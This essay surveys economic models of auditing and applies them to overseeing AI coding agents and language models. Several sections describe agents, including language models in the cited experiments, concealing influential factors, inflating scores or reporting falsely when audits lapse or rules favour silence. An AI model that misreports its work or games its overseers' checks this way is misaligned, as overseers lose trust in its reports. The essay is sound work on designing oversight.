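In *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, Achim and Knoepfle (2025) study a single long-lived agent whose quality depends on its own effort. Their examples include a supplier that must maintain safety standards and a government that receives foreign aid. The closest AI counterpart is probably a vendor that has to keep its coding agent's reports accurate across updates.

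Quality is either good or bad. From time to time a shock arrives that can change it, and the more effort the agent is making at that moment, the more likely quality is to be good afterwards. The verifier decides at every moment whether to use the agent, which benefits from being used. It can pay for an inspection, which reveals the current quality. It can't impose fines or commit to future inspections. (In a 2024 model by the same economists, fines and a shared record of past conduct let the verifier do better.)

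Let $p$ be trust, the probability that quality is good, $\eta$ the agent's effort on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ now the rate at which shocks arrive. Between inspections, trust changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \lambda(\eta - p),$$

so it moves toward the current level of effort. An inspection raises it to 1 or lowers it to 0.

Suppose shocks arrive once a year on average. The verifier gains 1 a year from using a good-quality agent and loses 1 a year from using a bad-quality one, so it uses the agent when trust is above 0.5. It discounts the future by 10% a year and loses 0.04 with each inspection. If the agent places a high enough value on being used, one equilibrium is a cycle.

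The cycle begins when the agent passes an inspection. Trust is then 1 and another inspection would reveal nothing new, so the verifier stops inspecting for a while. The agent makes no effort during this break. Effort pays off only at the next inspection, and a shock may undo it before then, so effort is worth more when an inspection is near. If the agent were willing to work early in the break, it would be even more willing to work later, and trust would rise instead of falling. The verifier would then never inspect again, so the agent would have had no reason to work.

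After about three months, trust has fallen to 0.78 and the verifier begins to inspect at random times, at a constant rate. A fixed date would not work, because the agent would work hard as the date approached and the verifier would then have no reason to inspect. As trust falls further, the agent gradually works harder, and trust levels off at about 0.62. If the agent passes the next inspection, the cycle starts again.

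If it fails, trust drops to 0 and the verifier stops using the agent. The agent then makes full effort to regain the verifier's trust. Trust rises to 0.40 after about six months, at which point the verifier inspects on a fixed date. Both sides want this inspection, because the verifier wants to know whether it can use the agent again and the agent wants to show that the verifier can. If quality is good, trust returns to 1. Otherwise the recovery starts over.

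Achim and Knoepfle cite real examples of some of these features. The US workplace safety agency leaves at least two years between inspections. In Pakistan and Kenya, rising corruption led foreign donors to freeze aid until the governments began reforms.

Recovery after a failed inspection is not guaranteed, because the agent will work only if it expects another inspection, and the verifier will inspect only if it expects that the agent has been working. If the agent expects no inspection and the verifier expects no work, the relationship ends. Communication can help if the agent can observe its own quality. The agent reports an improvement when one occurs, and the verifier inspects at once. Some of these reports must be false, since otherwise the verifier would believe them without inspecting. When trust is high, reports don't help, because the agent would always choose whichever message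 made an inspection least likely.

If the verifier could commit to an inspection policy, it would either never use or inspect the agent, or inspect at a fixed rate, always use the agent, and have the agent always work. The fixed rate would require it to inspect even when it already knew that quality was good. Without commitment, the verifier skips those inspections, so every pass is followed by a break from inspection in which quality can decline.

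### Why cheaper inspections can end effort

If inspections become cheaper, the verifier inspects sooner. In the example, when the cost falls from 0.04 to 0.018, the break after a passed inspection shrinks from three months to two. The agent then gains less by passing, because it is during the break that the verifier uses the agent whatever its quality and the agent need not make any effort.

The shorter break makes effort no longer worthwhile for some agents. Achim and Knoepfle prove this for the equilibrium in which a single failed inspection ends the relationship. In that equilibrium, the agent works only if the value it places on being used exceeds a certain level. Cheaper inspections raise that level, so an agent that was just above it stops working. Cheaper audits also reduced good conduct in one case of the grant model with fixed types, but that happened because fewer strategic agents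 kept their place.

Che and colleagues view extra auditing more favorably because their agents have no future payoffs at stake, so an additional audit only makes lying riskier. Achim and Knoepfle's agent pays no fine and works in order to be used later. More frequent inspections give it a stronger reason to work before the next inspection, but they also reduce the benefit it can expect afterwards, and the second effect can be larger.

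The two models also differ in when audits happen. In Che and colleagues' model, the verifier audits most right after catching a lie, because lies tend to cluster in time. In Achim and Knoepfle's, the verifier doesn't inspect right after an inspection, whatever the result, because it has just learned the agent's quality. A company that re-runs tests on many separate sessions is closer to the first case. A company that renews a vendor's contract as long as the vendor's agent passes inspection is closer to the second, and should consider how its checks affect the value of that contract.

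## How a visible record of auditing can stand in for commitment

The verifier at the end of the last section skipped audits when it already knew the result. It might carry them out anyway if skipping one had consequences. An agent that can see audits will notice when an expected one is skipped, and may conclude that the verifier has stopped checking. If the agent then stops being honest, the verifier can lose much more than it saved by skipping the audit. This threat can replace commitment as long as the relationship has no fixed end and the agent can tell when an audit has been skipped.

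### Recognizing a lapse

The company and the coding agent now play repeatedly with the numbers from the one-round game, so an audit costs the company 1 and the deterrence rate is 20%. The company knows that the agent is strategic. After each report, a lottery that both sides can see calls for an audit with probability 20%. The agent tells the truth as long as the company has followed every draw. If the company skips a required audit, both sides play the one-round equilibrium from then on.

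The company loses 0.2 a round while it follows the lottery and 1 a round after a lapse. Skipping an audit therefore saves 1 now and adds 0.8 to the loss in every later round. With a discount factor of $\delta$, the later losses are worth $0.8\,\delta/(1-\delta)$ today, which is more than 1 whenever $\delta$ is above 0.56. At $\delta = 0.9$ they are worth 7.2, so the company audits a report even though it fully expects the report to be true.

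Now suppose the company draws the lottery in private. When no audit takes place, the agent cannot tell whether the draw called for none or the company skipped one. The company will then audit only if its prospects are better after an audit than after none, by enough to cover the cost. In every round where an audit might happen, auditing has to be one of the company's best choices, so its total loss can be no lower than if it audited every time. Rounds in which an audit could not happen would be worse, because the agent would lie in them. The company therefore loses at least 1 a round, the loss in the one-round equilibrium, and gets none of the benefit of commitment.

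Announcing the dates in advance does not help in this game either, because the agent would lie in every round without a scheduled audit. Predictable audits save money only if they can reveal something about earlier rounds. In software they often can, because a shortcut the agent took on Monday may still be in the code on Friday.

### Inspections that reveal nothing new

Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, study an agent whose past conduct leaves this kind of trace. The agent, for example a bank that has to maintain its risk controls, is at any time either in compliance or in breach. As in Achim and Knoepfle's 2025 model, shocks arrive at rate $\lambda$, and the agent's effort affects whether it is in compliance after each shock. Full effort leads to compliance with probability $\alpha < 1$, so even a diligent agent is sometimes in breach. The agent sees its own state and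 reports it. The verifier can inspect at a cost and impose fines up to a limit, but it cannot commit to future inspections.

Achim and Knoepfle look for the cheapest equilibrium in which the agent always works and always reports truthfully. It has these rules:

- While the agent reports compliance, it pays no fines and the verifier inspects at regular intervals.
- When the agent reports a breach, it pays a lump sum, which is lower early in the inspection cycle, and then a constant fine until it is back in compliance. The verifier does not inspect during this time.
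- If an inspection exposed a false report, the agent would pay the maximum penalty.
- If the verifier missed an inspection date, the agent would stop working and leave.

Since the reports are true, the verifier knows the result of every inspection beforehand. It inspects only to show that it is still inspecting.

Suppose both sides discount the future by 10% a year, a year of effort costs the agent 1, shocks arrive once a year on average, $\alpha$ is 90%, and the maximum penalty leaves the agent with a loss of 20. Achim and Knoepfle's formulas then give an inspection every 20 months. An agent that reports a breach immediately after an inspection pays no lump sum. One that reports ten months after an inspection pays 1.8, and one that reports just before the next inspection pays 5.8. The constant fine is 1.4 a year.

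The lump sum has to rise because an agent in breach is tempted to keep quiet, hoping that another shock will restore compliance before the verifier comes. Just before an inspection, admitting a breach costs the agent as much as being caught. Inspecting an agent that admits a breach would be pointless, because the agent has to pay for the admission and so has no reason to make a false one. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar program, which reduces penalties for firms that promptly disclose violations they have found themselves.

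On an inspection date, the verifier can either carry out this inspection and all later ones, at a total discounted cost of about 5.6 inspections, or let the relationship break down. It inspects if a breakdown would cost more. But a high cost of failure does not always keep a real verifier vigilant. From the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration let aircraft manufacturers certify more and more of their own work to save money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, a congressional investigation put much of the blame on "grossly insufficient oversight".

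### Why the dates have to be predictable

If the verifier in this model could commit, it would do better to inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection on every day of compliance. In the example, the average time between inspections would rise from 20 months to more than six years. An agent that conceals a breach just after a scheduled inspection has 20 months to recover, but under random inspections the verifier might come the next day. The agent would also no longer pay the rising lump sums, so the relationship would be worth more to it and it would have more to lose if an inspection exposed a lie.

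If the verifier cannot commit, random inspection dates save it nothing, for the same reason as in the company's private lottery. Suppose the verifier might inspect in March or in September. It will leave the choice to chance only if both dates cost it the same overall. Waiting until September postpones the expense, so inspecting then must lead to higher later costs that cancel the saving. Achim and Knoepfle show that the verifier could replace any such lottery with one of its possible dates at no extra cost and without weakening the agent's incentives. A fixed date is also easier to enforce, since the agent notices at once if the verifier misses it.

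The number of extra inspections that predictability requires depends on how long the effects of past effort last. The table uses Achim and Knoepfle's formulas to show the total number of inspections at different shock rates, with later inspections discounted.

| Average time between shocks | Fixed dates: time between inspections | Fixed dates: total cost | Random dates: average time between inspections | Random dates: total cost |
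|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 22 months | 4.5 | 34 months | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 20 months | 4.6 | 76 months | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 8 months | 11.4 | 91 months | 1.2 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 29 | 94 months | 1.1 |

When shocks are frequent, the agent's state today says little about its state at the next inspection. An agent in breach will probably be back in compliance by then, so the verifier has to inspect very often. As shocks become still more frequent, the cost grows without limit. Random inspections become cheaper instead, because the threat of an inspection is always immediate and effort quickly shows in the agent's state. (If shocks come less than once in eight years, neither scheme works in the example, because effort then affects the agent's state too rarely for a penalty of 20 to motivate it.)

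For the company with the coding agent, the shock rate corresponds roughly to how quickly new work overwrites old work. A monthly audit on a fixed date could work if false reports leave faults that stay in the code for a year, but it would achieve little if the agent rewrites the same files every day.

### The choice of dates when the verifier can commit

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, assume commitment from the start. They study a firm that earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. Each inspection reveals the firm's current quality to the public, and there are no fines. Quality changes with shocks, much as compliance does in Achim and Knoepfle's model. The firm makes full effort at a given moment if it expects the next inspection soon enough, which means that

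$$E\left[e^{-(r+\lambda)\tau}\right] \ge \frac{k(r+\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the time until the next inspection, $r$ the discount rate and $k$ the cost of effort. The left-hand side discounts the inspection for the firm's impatience and for the chance that a shock wipes out the effect of today's effort before then.

With a discount rate of 10%, one shock a year and $k=0.3$, fixed inspections have to take place every 12 months, but random ones only every 22 months on average. Random inspections can be less frequent because a constant rate gives the firm just enough motivation every day. A fixed schedule has to motivate the firm even on the day after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away, so it provides more motivation than necessary for the rest of the year.

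The verifier may also want the information for its own decisions. Random inspections are then wasteful, because some come so soon after the last one that there is little new to learn. Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates are best if information is all that matters. When both motives matter, the best plan may combine fixed and random timing, with no inspections for a set time, then some chance of one at the end of that time, and a constant random rate afterwards. Varas and colleagues give the examples of US restaurant hygiene inspections, which are random, and aircraft inspections, which the FAA requires at fixed intervals.

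Achim and Knoepfle cite another model with commitment, in which random inspections are best if the agent has to prevent a breakdown and fixed dates are best if it has to achieve a breakthrough. Suppose that neglect leaves permanent evidence and that a failed inspection ends the project. A bank that neglects its risks may collapse before a distant inspection date, so that date does little to deter it, whereas a random inspection could come tomorrow. An entrepreneur who diverts an investor's money delays the breakthrough that would end the project, so the project is likely to last until the inspection and a fixed date is a strong deterrent. If neither a breakdown nor a breakthrough could end the project, fixed and random dates would cost the same. The advantage of random dates in the other two models therefore depends partly on evidence that fades.

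A verifier that lacks commitment can't act on most of this advice. Varas and colleagues note that the threat of a breakdown could easily keep a verifier to fixed inspection dates. For random dates, they suggest that a verifier with many agents inspect a fixed share of them in every period, since the agents could then see whether it had inspected that share.

### A reputation for vigilance

In the examples so far, the agent stops being honest after a lapse because both sides expect it to. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) adds uncertainty about the verifier. The agent thinks the verifier may be a vigilant type that audits in every round, and a strategic verifier can pass for this type as long as it keeps auditing. The agent sees whether an audit takes place, so one skipped audit proves that the verifier is not the vigilant type, and no later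 audit can restore its reputation. The verifier also does not know whether the agent is the honest type. If an audit exposes a lie, the relationship ends.

The model's payoffs do not support Lukyanov's conclusion that audits taper off as the agent builds a reputation for honesty. In the model's equations, the verifier gains from auditing only by appearing vigilant. It receives a benefit $B$ from a true report and nothing from a false one, whether or not it audits. An audit costs $C$ and prevents no harm in the current round. Exposing a liar doesn't help the verifier later either, because it gets nothing once the relationship ends and could never get less than nothing by staying.

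After one skipped audit, the verifier no longer has an appearance of commitment to protect. Suppose that $B$ is 10, $C$ is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and trust is 0.5, and that a strategic agent lies in every round from then on. An agent known to be honest would be worth 100 to the verifier, so the relationship is worth 50. An audit would turn it into an even chance of 100 or nothing, which still averages 50 before subtracting $C$, so the verifier never audits again. The same holds in every equilibrium of the kind Lukyanov studies, where behavior depends only on the two sides' current beliefs. For audits to continue after a lapse, the value of the relationship divided by trust would have to rise by some minimum amount with every clean audit, and it cannot rise forever. The model therefore predicts that auditing stops suddenly.

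In the paper's own proof, the net cost of an audit falls as trust rises. This would also mean more audits of trusted agents, yet the paper concludes that there will be fewer. A proof in the first version of the paper has a different problem. Lukyanov adds a reward for catching a lie, though the main model's payoffs include no such reward. With a reward of $R$, an audit would no longer be worth its cost in the current round once trust passed $1-C/R$. This familiar trust threshold would exist even if nobody cared about vigilance.

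Vigilance also deters lying only weakly in this model, because a strategic agent keeps what it gains from a lie even when an audit exposes it. The agent loses only the future of the relationship, which it values only because the verifier may stop auditing. In the example, once the agent is about 99% sure that the verifier will always audit, it does best to lie immediately. Achim and Knoepfle avoid this problem by letting the verifier impose fines.

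A single missed audit is less damaging if audits sometimes don't happen for reasons outside the verifier's control, as in Lukyanov's model of inspectors with limited capacity, because a missed audit then doesn't prove that the verifier lapsed.

### Deterrence that lasts and oversight that decays

Some verifiers can't choose when to show that they are vigilant. The police, for example, can publicize an arrest only after they have caught someone. Publicized arrests tend to reduce offending for a while, an effect known as residual deterrence. Dilmé and Garrett (2017; published in a journal in 2019 as *Residual Deterrence*) explain it by the resources needed to start enforcement, for example to hire specialists, do research and coordinate staff. A publicized arrest suggests to potential offenders that officials have already spent these resources and need fewer to continue.

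The company with the coding agent faces a similar cost when it first sets up a system to re-run tests. An agent that learns an audit has exposed a false report has reason to think that the system exists and that further audits will be cheap. That evidence makes future audits more credible than an announcement would, but it does not commit the company to carrying them out.

In *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance*, Halac and Prat (2016) describe the opposite process. A manager can invest in a way of noticing good work, but it may break down and is expensive to replace. The longer a worker goes without recognition, the less they believe the manager is still paying attention, and the less effort they make. The manager responds by investing, but not enough to stop the decline, and eventually invests less and less. A return to high performance becomes increasingly unlikely.

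The manager's investment is private, so it cannot reassure the worker until it leads to recognition. Achim and Knoepfle's verifier avoids this decline because the agent sees each inspection and knows when to expect the next. But if a company re-runs tests silently and reports back only when it finds a fault, a truthful agent has no sign that anyone is still checking.

### Whether a learned agent can hold the verifier to its audits

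All of these remedies require an agent that notices audits and changes its behavior when they stop, but it does not have to notice every skipped audit. In the example with the public lottery and a discount factor of 0.9, the company loses 7.2 in later rounds if the agent notices a skipped audit. The company will therefore keep auditing as long as the agent notices at least one in seven skipped audits.

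If a language model has fixed weights and starts every session without memory, skipped audits don't affect its later reports. The company therefore has nothing to lose by skipping audits, and the record of past audits influences neither the company nor the model.

The company could give the model a memory of past audits by including a log of them in its instructions. But if the company writes the log itself, it can skip an audit and enter a clean result. The log can commit the company to auditing only if the model can check the entries or someone else keeps the log.

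Lapses in auditing can also affect the model through training. If a developer audits fewer reports during training, more false reports earn a reward, and the next version may produce more of them. The model can react this way without memory or an understanding of the verifier's motives. The reaction comes late, but a delay of a few months matters little to a patient developer that foresees it. A developer that does not foresee it may fail to notice the change, because it has cut back the audits that would have exposed the false reports. The mechanism is also weak for a single customer among thousands, whose skipped audits have almost no effect on the next version.

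The staff of a vendor that sells a coding agent can see how often a large customer audits the agent's work, remember it from one contract to the next, and put less effort into accurate reporting when the audits stop. Achim and Knoepfle's model therefore fits the relationship between vendor and customer better than the one between the customer and a single session of the agent.

Che and colleagues' model implies that the verifier should keep its findings private so that agents cannot track its suspicion. Making audits visible can conflict with this advice. Auditing on fixed dates avoids part of the conflict, because agents cannot learn from the dates what earlier audits found, but it also prevents the verifier from concentrating audits on the periods when lies are most likely.

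The threat also depends on the agent responding to a lapse in auditing by reporting less honestly, which no developer would want to train a model to do. If training produced a model that reported truthfully even when unaudited, the company could skip audits without being punished. But it could not distinguish that model from one that had not yet detected that the audits had stopped.

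## Audit rules fixed in advance that adapt to reports

A verifier with commitment can fix in advance a rule for how its audits depend on the agent's reports and the results of earlier audits, instead of using a constant audit rate. Such a rule can require fewer audits, because the verifier concentrates them where they deter most and doesn't have to decide afresh in every round. But if audits depend on reports, the agent can choose its reports partly to avoid being audited.

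The tax authority's cutoff rule did not have this problem because the authority audited people who reported low incomes, and a tax evader wants to report a low income. The problem arises when the auditor targets reports that a truthful agent would send and a dishonest one can easily avoid sending.

### Asking a model what influenced its answer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a case of this kind in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A language model answers a question and then gives each part of the input, or factor, a score between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the answer. To audit a factor, the verifier replaces it several times and counts how often the answer changes. The factor's true influence, $\Delta_j$, is the probability that a replacement changes the answer. Each replacement requires another call to the model, so the verifier can audit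 only some factors.

In the paper's example, the model must say which of two candidates is more likely to get a job that requires punctuality and strong qualifications. Candidate A, a 28-year-old white man, is punctual and has worked in the field for three years. Candidate B, a 35-year-old Black woman, has worked in it for five years but arrives five minutes late. The model answers "Candidate A". The five factors are the candidates' identity, their behavior, the job requirements, their qualifications and the wording of the question. Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" leaves the answer unchanged, so identity has an influence of 0. Removing the punctuality requirement changes the answer to B, so the job requirements have an influence of 1. The wording also has an influence of 1. The truthful report is therefore (0, 0, 1, 0, 1).

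For each audited factor, the model loses the squared difference between its score $p_j$ and the measured influence. If the verifier uses $n$ replacements, the expected loss is

$$(p_j-\Delta_j)^2+\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}.$$

The first term penalizes misreporting. The second comes from measurement noise in the audits, and the model's report doesn't affect it. So if the verifier fixes each factor's audit probability in advance, the truth is the model's single best report.

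### Why under-reporting escapes scrutiny

Auditing the factors that the model calls important can make an all-zero report score better than a truthful one. Under a proportional rule with a budget of $k$ audits, the verifier audits factor $j$ with probability $k\,p_j/\sum_l p_l$. A factor that the model scores 0 is never audited, so a model that scores every factor 0 faces no audits and loses nothing. A truthful model loses a little on average whenever a factor it reports has an influence strictly between 0 and 1, because the measured influence will sometimes differ from the true one. Suppose that the job requirements and the wording each change the answer 90% of the time, and that the verifier audits one factor with three replacements. The truthful report then loses 0.03 on average, while the all-zero report loses nothing. More replacements would reduce the truthful report's loss but never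 eliminate it.

In the original hiring example, concealing every factor does no better than reporting truthfully. All the influences are 0 or 1, so there is no noise, and by Zhang and colleagues' own formula a truthful report also loses nothing. The example is therefore less clear-cut than they suggest when they write that a rational agent would conceal every factor.

The verifier could try to encourage openness by giving the model a bonus for each audited factor that it reported as important. The model then gains by inflating factors that don't matter. With a bonus of 0.25, a score of 0.3 for identity brings a net gain of 0.25 − 0.09, or 0.16, whenever the verifier audits it, while a score of 0 brings nothing. In general, any score below the square root of the bonus brings a net gain. With the bonus in the paper, the model's best report scores both identity and qualifications at about 0.39,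 though neither affected the answer.

An audit floor works better. The verifier reserves a share $\alpha$ of its budget, spreads it evenly over all $m$ factors, and allocates the rest in proportion to the model's scores:

$$\sigma_j=\alpha\,\frac{k}{m}+(1-\alpha)\,k\,\frac{p_j}{\sum_l p_l}.$$

With one audit, five factors and a 10% floor, every factor has at least a 2% chance of being audited. In the original hiring example, the all-zero report now loses 0.04 on average, and the truthful report still loses nothing. Because this penalizes silence, the verifier no longer needs a bonus, and without the bonus there is no reason for large-scale inflation.

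### How large the floor has to be

Write $c_j$ for the noise term $\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)/n$. The truth beats the all-zero report when the floor exceeds

$$\alpha^*=\frac{1}{1+R},\qquad R=\frac{\sum_j\Delta_j\,\sum_j\Delta_j^2}{m\sum_j\Delta_j c_j}.$$

The table applies this to a version of the hiring example in which two of the five factors matter equally and the verifier uses three replacements.

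| Influence of the two factors | Floor above which truth beats silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 8.5% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% |

A 10% floor is high enough if the factors that matter change the answer almost every time, but too low if they change it only half the time or less. Using 30 replacements instead of three would lower the last figure to 8%, but each audit would take ten times as much work.

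The proof compares truthful reporting only with complete silence. Zhang and colleagues tested partly distorted reports numerically and found that truthful reporting did better than all of them when the floor was at least 10%. By their formula, however, small exaggerations can still do better than the truth. With influences of 90% and a 10% floor, a model that also gives each of the three irrelevant factors a score of 0.1 reduces its expected loss from 0.028 to 0.026, because the extra claims shift audits away from the two noisy factors. Only audit rates that don't depend on the report remove this incentive.

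### Tests on five language models

Zhang and colleagues measured these influences for three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models. They used 200 questions from each of four benchmarks: BBQ (social bias), GSM8K (school mathematics), HotpotQA (questions that require combining information from several paragraphs) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with background facts). They calculated what a perfectly rational agent would report in each of the 4,000 cases.

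| Audit rule | Factors concealed | Factors inflated | Factors reported truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| Proportional with bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Independent of the report | 0% | 0% | 100% |

63.1% appears twice, probably because that is the share of factors with no influence. The agent would then have truthfully scored those factors 0 under the proportional rule and inflated them for the bonus, which would mean the proportional rule led it to conceal every factor that mattered. Some of this concealment may depend on how the simulation resolved ties. In StrategyQA, for example, the verifier deletes a fact and the answer either changes or doesn't, so there is no noise to avoid.

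In a sample of 600 cases, a 10% floor raised truthful reporting to 98.4%. The result was the same with two other scoring formulas, so it doesn't depend on squared errors.

The experiments with real models give weaker evidence. In the single-shot experiment, each model chose from a menu that included the truthful report and the all-zero report. When the menu listed the expected reward for each option, the models almost always chose the all-zero report under the proportional rule and the truthful report under the rule that ignored reports. When they had only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. Yet the description of the proportional rule stated that factors scored 0 were "essentially never audited". The models were much worse at working out which report a rule favored than at picking the largest number from a list.

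In the multi-round experiment, the models received their scores after each round. Proportional auditing led to more concealment and less accurate reports, as the theory predicts. The difference was clearest for the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which played 20 rounds. It appeared early and stayed stable. Zhang and colleagues treat this result as a sign of the effect's direction, not as equilibrium behavior.

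A floor also helps catch unintended errors. In one BBQ question, Helen does badly on the math part of an interview and John does well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John is good at math. Its answer changed when the verifier swapped the identities, but the model had given identity a score of 0. Under a proportional rule, the verifier would never have checked identity. Similarly, if a company asks its coding agent to list the risky parts of a change and engineers review only those parts, the agent does best to list none, and the engineers will also miss any risks the agent failed to notice.

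### Learning how much an agent has to lose

A rule can also depend on the history of the relationship. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that gives one resource, such as an hour on a shared computer, to one of $K$ agents in each of $T$ rounds. Each agent knows how much the resource is worth to it that round, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a value. The planner chooses the agent with the highest report and can then pay for an audit of that agent. The planner can't charge for the resource or take it back, and at the start it knows nothing about how the agents' values vary.

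The only threat is permanent exclusion. An agent that overstates its value gains at most 1 now, and if an audit follows, it loses everything it would have gained later. It therefore tells the truth if the audit rate multiplied by its expected future gains is at least 1. If agent $i$ gains $\mu_i$ per round on average, a planner that knew this could audit its wins in round $t$ at the rate

$$\frac{1}{(T-t)\,\mu_i},$$

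up to a maximum of 1. For an agent that gains 0.2 per round, the rate is 0.5% with 1,000 rounds left, 5% with 100 left and 50% with 10 left. In the last few rounds not even a certain audit deters lying, but the planner then catches every liar, so each agent can profit from this only once. If the agent wins 30% of the rounds and is truthful, the planner audits it about 10 times in 1,000 rounds and 13 times in 10,000.

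In reality, the planner has to estimate $\mu_i$ from the behavior of agents that would like to mislead it. It therefore ignores the reported values and counts how often each agent wins. It assumes a win is worth at least some known amount $c$, so an agent that wins a share $q$ of the rounds gains at least $cq$ per round on average. Until it has an estimate, it audits every win.

Agents could still exploit this method by waiting to see whether chance was about to produce a bad estimate, and cheating only then. Dai and colleagues illustrate how this could raise the probability of a bad estimate over $T$ rounds from $1/T$ to $1/\sqrt{T}$, or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 when there are 10,000 rounds. To prevent this, they let every agent object to an estimate. If the estimate for one agent is too high, the planner will audit that agent too rarely and the agent can take wins from its rivals, so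 the rivals object. If the estimate is too low, the agent faces too many audits and objects itself. This requires the agents to know how each other's values vary, even though the planner does not.

This rule has an equilibrium in which the total loss from giving the resource to the wrong agent is at most $K^2$, however long the relationship lasts. The number of audits grows in proportion to $K^3\log T/c$. A constant audit rate $p$ requires $pT$ audits and limits the loss to $K(K-1)/p$. The table compares the two rules for three equally successful agents and $c=0.5$. The constant rate is set at two in three, so the limit on the loss is 9 under both rules. The comparison assumes accurate estimates and leaves out the audits needed to obtain them.

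| Rounds | Audits at the constant rate | Audits under the adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 667 | 580 |
| 100,000 | 66,700 | 1,690 |
| 1,000,000 | 667,000 | 2,240 |

The adaptive rule saves little in a short relationship because it includes a large safety margin. In this example, the planner audits each of the last 240 rounds. Any rule needs some audits. If the expected number of audits falls below a certain constant, the loss can grow almost as fast as the square root of $T$, even when the planner knows how the agents' values vary.

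The guarantee also holds if agents can inflate the result of an audit by a limited amount. They all then overstate by that amount, so their ranking stays the same.

### Auditing as new projects arrive

Audits become more frequent over time in this model, even though the agents keep passing them. *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality* (Li and Libgober, 2026) finds that the best rule can also make audits less frequent over time. In their model, a company's board wants to acquire one good firm. Each period, the chief executive finds a new target and knows whether it is good, but wants to acquire it either way. The board can pay to audit the executive's claim before deciding.

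Suppose good and bad targets are equally likely, a good one is worth 1 to the board and a bad one 0, an audit costs 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.8. The board's best plan lasts up to four periods. In the first three, it buys a target only if the executive calls it good, and it audits 31%, 28% and then 20% of such claims. In the fourth, it buys whatever is on offer without an audit. If an audit exposes a lie, the board buys nothing from then on.

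The rates are found by working backward. In the third period, an executive with a bad target can wait one period for certain approval, which is worth 0.8. A lie must therefore succeed at most 80% of the time, so the board audits 20% of claims. In the second period, waiting is worth only 0.72, so the board must audit 28%. The plan is worth 0.70 to the board, compared with 0.50 if it bought the first target unseen and 0.83 if audits were free.

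The pattern reverses if bad targets do harm and time is short. If a bad target is worth −2 and the board has only three periods, the board would rather buy nothing than accept a bad target at the end. An executive who keeps finding bad targets can expect less and less future gain, so the board audits 44%, then 60% and finally 100% of claims.

If an audit costs more than a good target is worth, the best plan may delay audits. During this first phase, when the executive claims to have a good target, the board chooses at random between buying it and never buying anything. The risk of losing every later chance keeps the executive honest.

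In both papers, the verifier audits less when the agent has more to lose from exposure. If a coding agent responds to its future prospects, a company that plans to replace it on a known date should audit it more as the date approaches, because the agent has less to lose.

### When adaptive rules add nothing

Sometimes a verifier gains nothing by reacting to reports. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider a large population of people applying for, say, a social benefit. Under a fixed policy, the verifier announces an audit rate for each kind of claim. Under an adaptive policy, it announces how these rates will depend on the number of applicants who make each claim. The verifier judges each policy by the equilibrium that leaves the verifier worst off.

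In one of their examples, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. Those who falsely claim the higher payment lose 4 if an audit exposes them. The deterrence rate for the higher claims is 25%. If an audit costs 1 and everyone reports truthfully at this rate, the verifier's payoff is 1.875 per applicant. But at exactly 25%, the applicants entitled to less are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and if they all lie, the verifier's payoff drops to 0.25. A fixed policy therefore needs a rate slightly above 25%.

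An adaptive policy can audit at exactly 25% and threaten to audit everyone if more than half of the applicants claim the higher payment. This threat rules out the bad equilibrium, but it only removes the tiny margin above 25% that a fixed policy needs. More generally, applicants respond to the audit rates they face, so any behavior that an adaptive policy can produce is also supported by some fixed set of rates. Das and colleagues prove that the best achievable payoff is the same for both kinds of policy if penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms. Their proof assumes that the verifier knows how many applicants qualify for each payment and that no single applicant affects the totals.

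A limited budget makes the threat harder to maintain. When all claims are truthful, the verifier in the example audits one applicant in eight. But if everyone claimed the higher payment, it would have to audit more than one in four to make lying unprofitable, so it needs about twice the capacity it normally uses.

A verifier that does not know the population can try a limited set of fixed policies and gradually favor those that work. Its average shortfall per round compared with the best fixed policy then shrinks toward zero. The applicants in this model react only to the current round's audit rates, so, unlike the agents that share a computer, they have no reason to mislead the verifier while it learns.

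### What the verifier must be willing to carry out

All four results assume that the verifier keeps to its rule, but what it must give up to do so depends on the rule. With an audit floor, the verifier has to check factors that the model scored 0. If it expects a truthful report, it expects these checks to show nothing new, so it would want to cut them first. As with the company's private lottery, a visible record of audits would not reveal that it had skipped them unless someone also published the draws.

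When an agent's lie triggers exclusion, the planner with the shared computer has to exclude a useful agent forever. Suppose there are three agents whose values are drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1. Excluding one lowers the average value of the best use from 0.875 to 0.833 per round, a loss of about 42 over 1,000 rounds. The lie did at most 0.5 of harm, so the planner would rather forgive it. Dai and colleagues assume full commitment and do not examine this temptation to forgive.

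The threat to audit all benefit applicants is only partly credible. If 55% of them claim the higher payment, about one in eleven of these claims is false, so an audit costs 1 and recovers 0.36 on average. Auditing everyone pays for itself only when more than two thirds claim the higher payment. The verifier also has to audit a quarter of the higher claims when it knows that all of them are true.

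Of the four, only Li and Libgober work out what happens when commitment is weaker. After the board catches a lie, both sides would rather start over than have the board never buy anything. If they can renegotiate, they restart the plan from the first period, so the executive has less to lose from being caught and the board has to audit more. In the four-period example, their conditions imply that the board would audit 71% of claims in the first period and buy anything in the second, and the plan's value would fall from 0.70 to 0.52.

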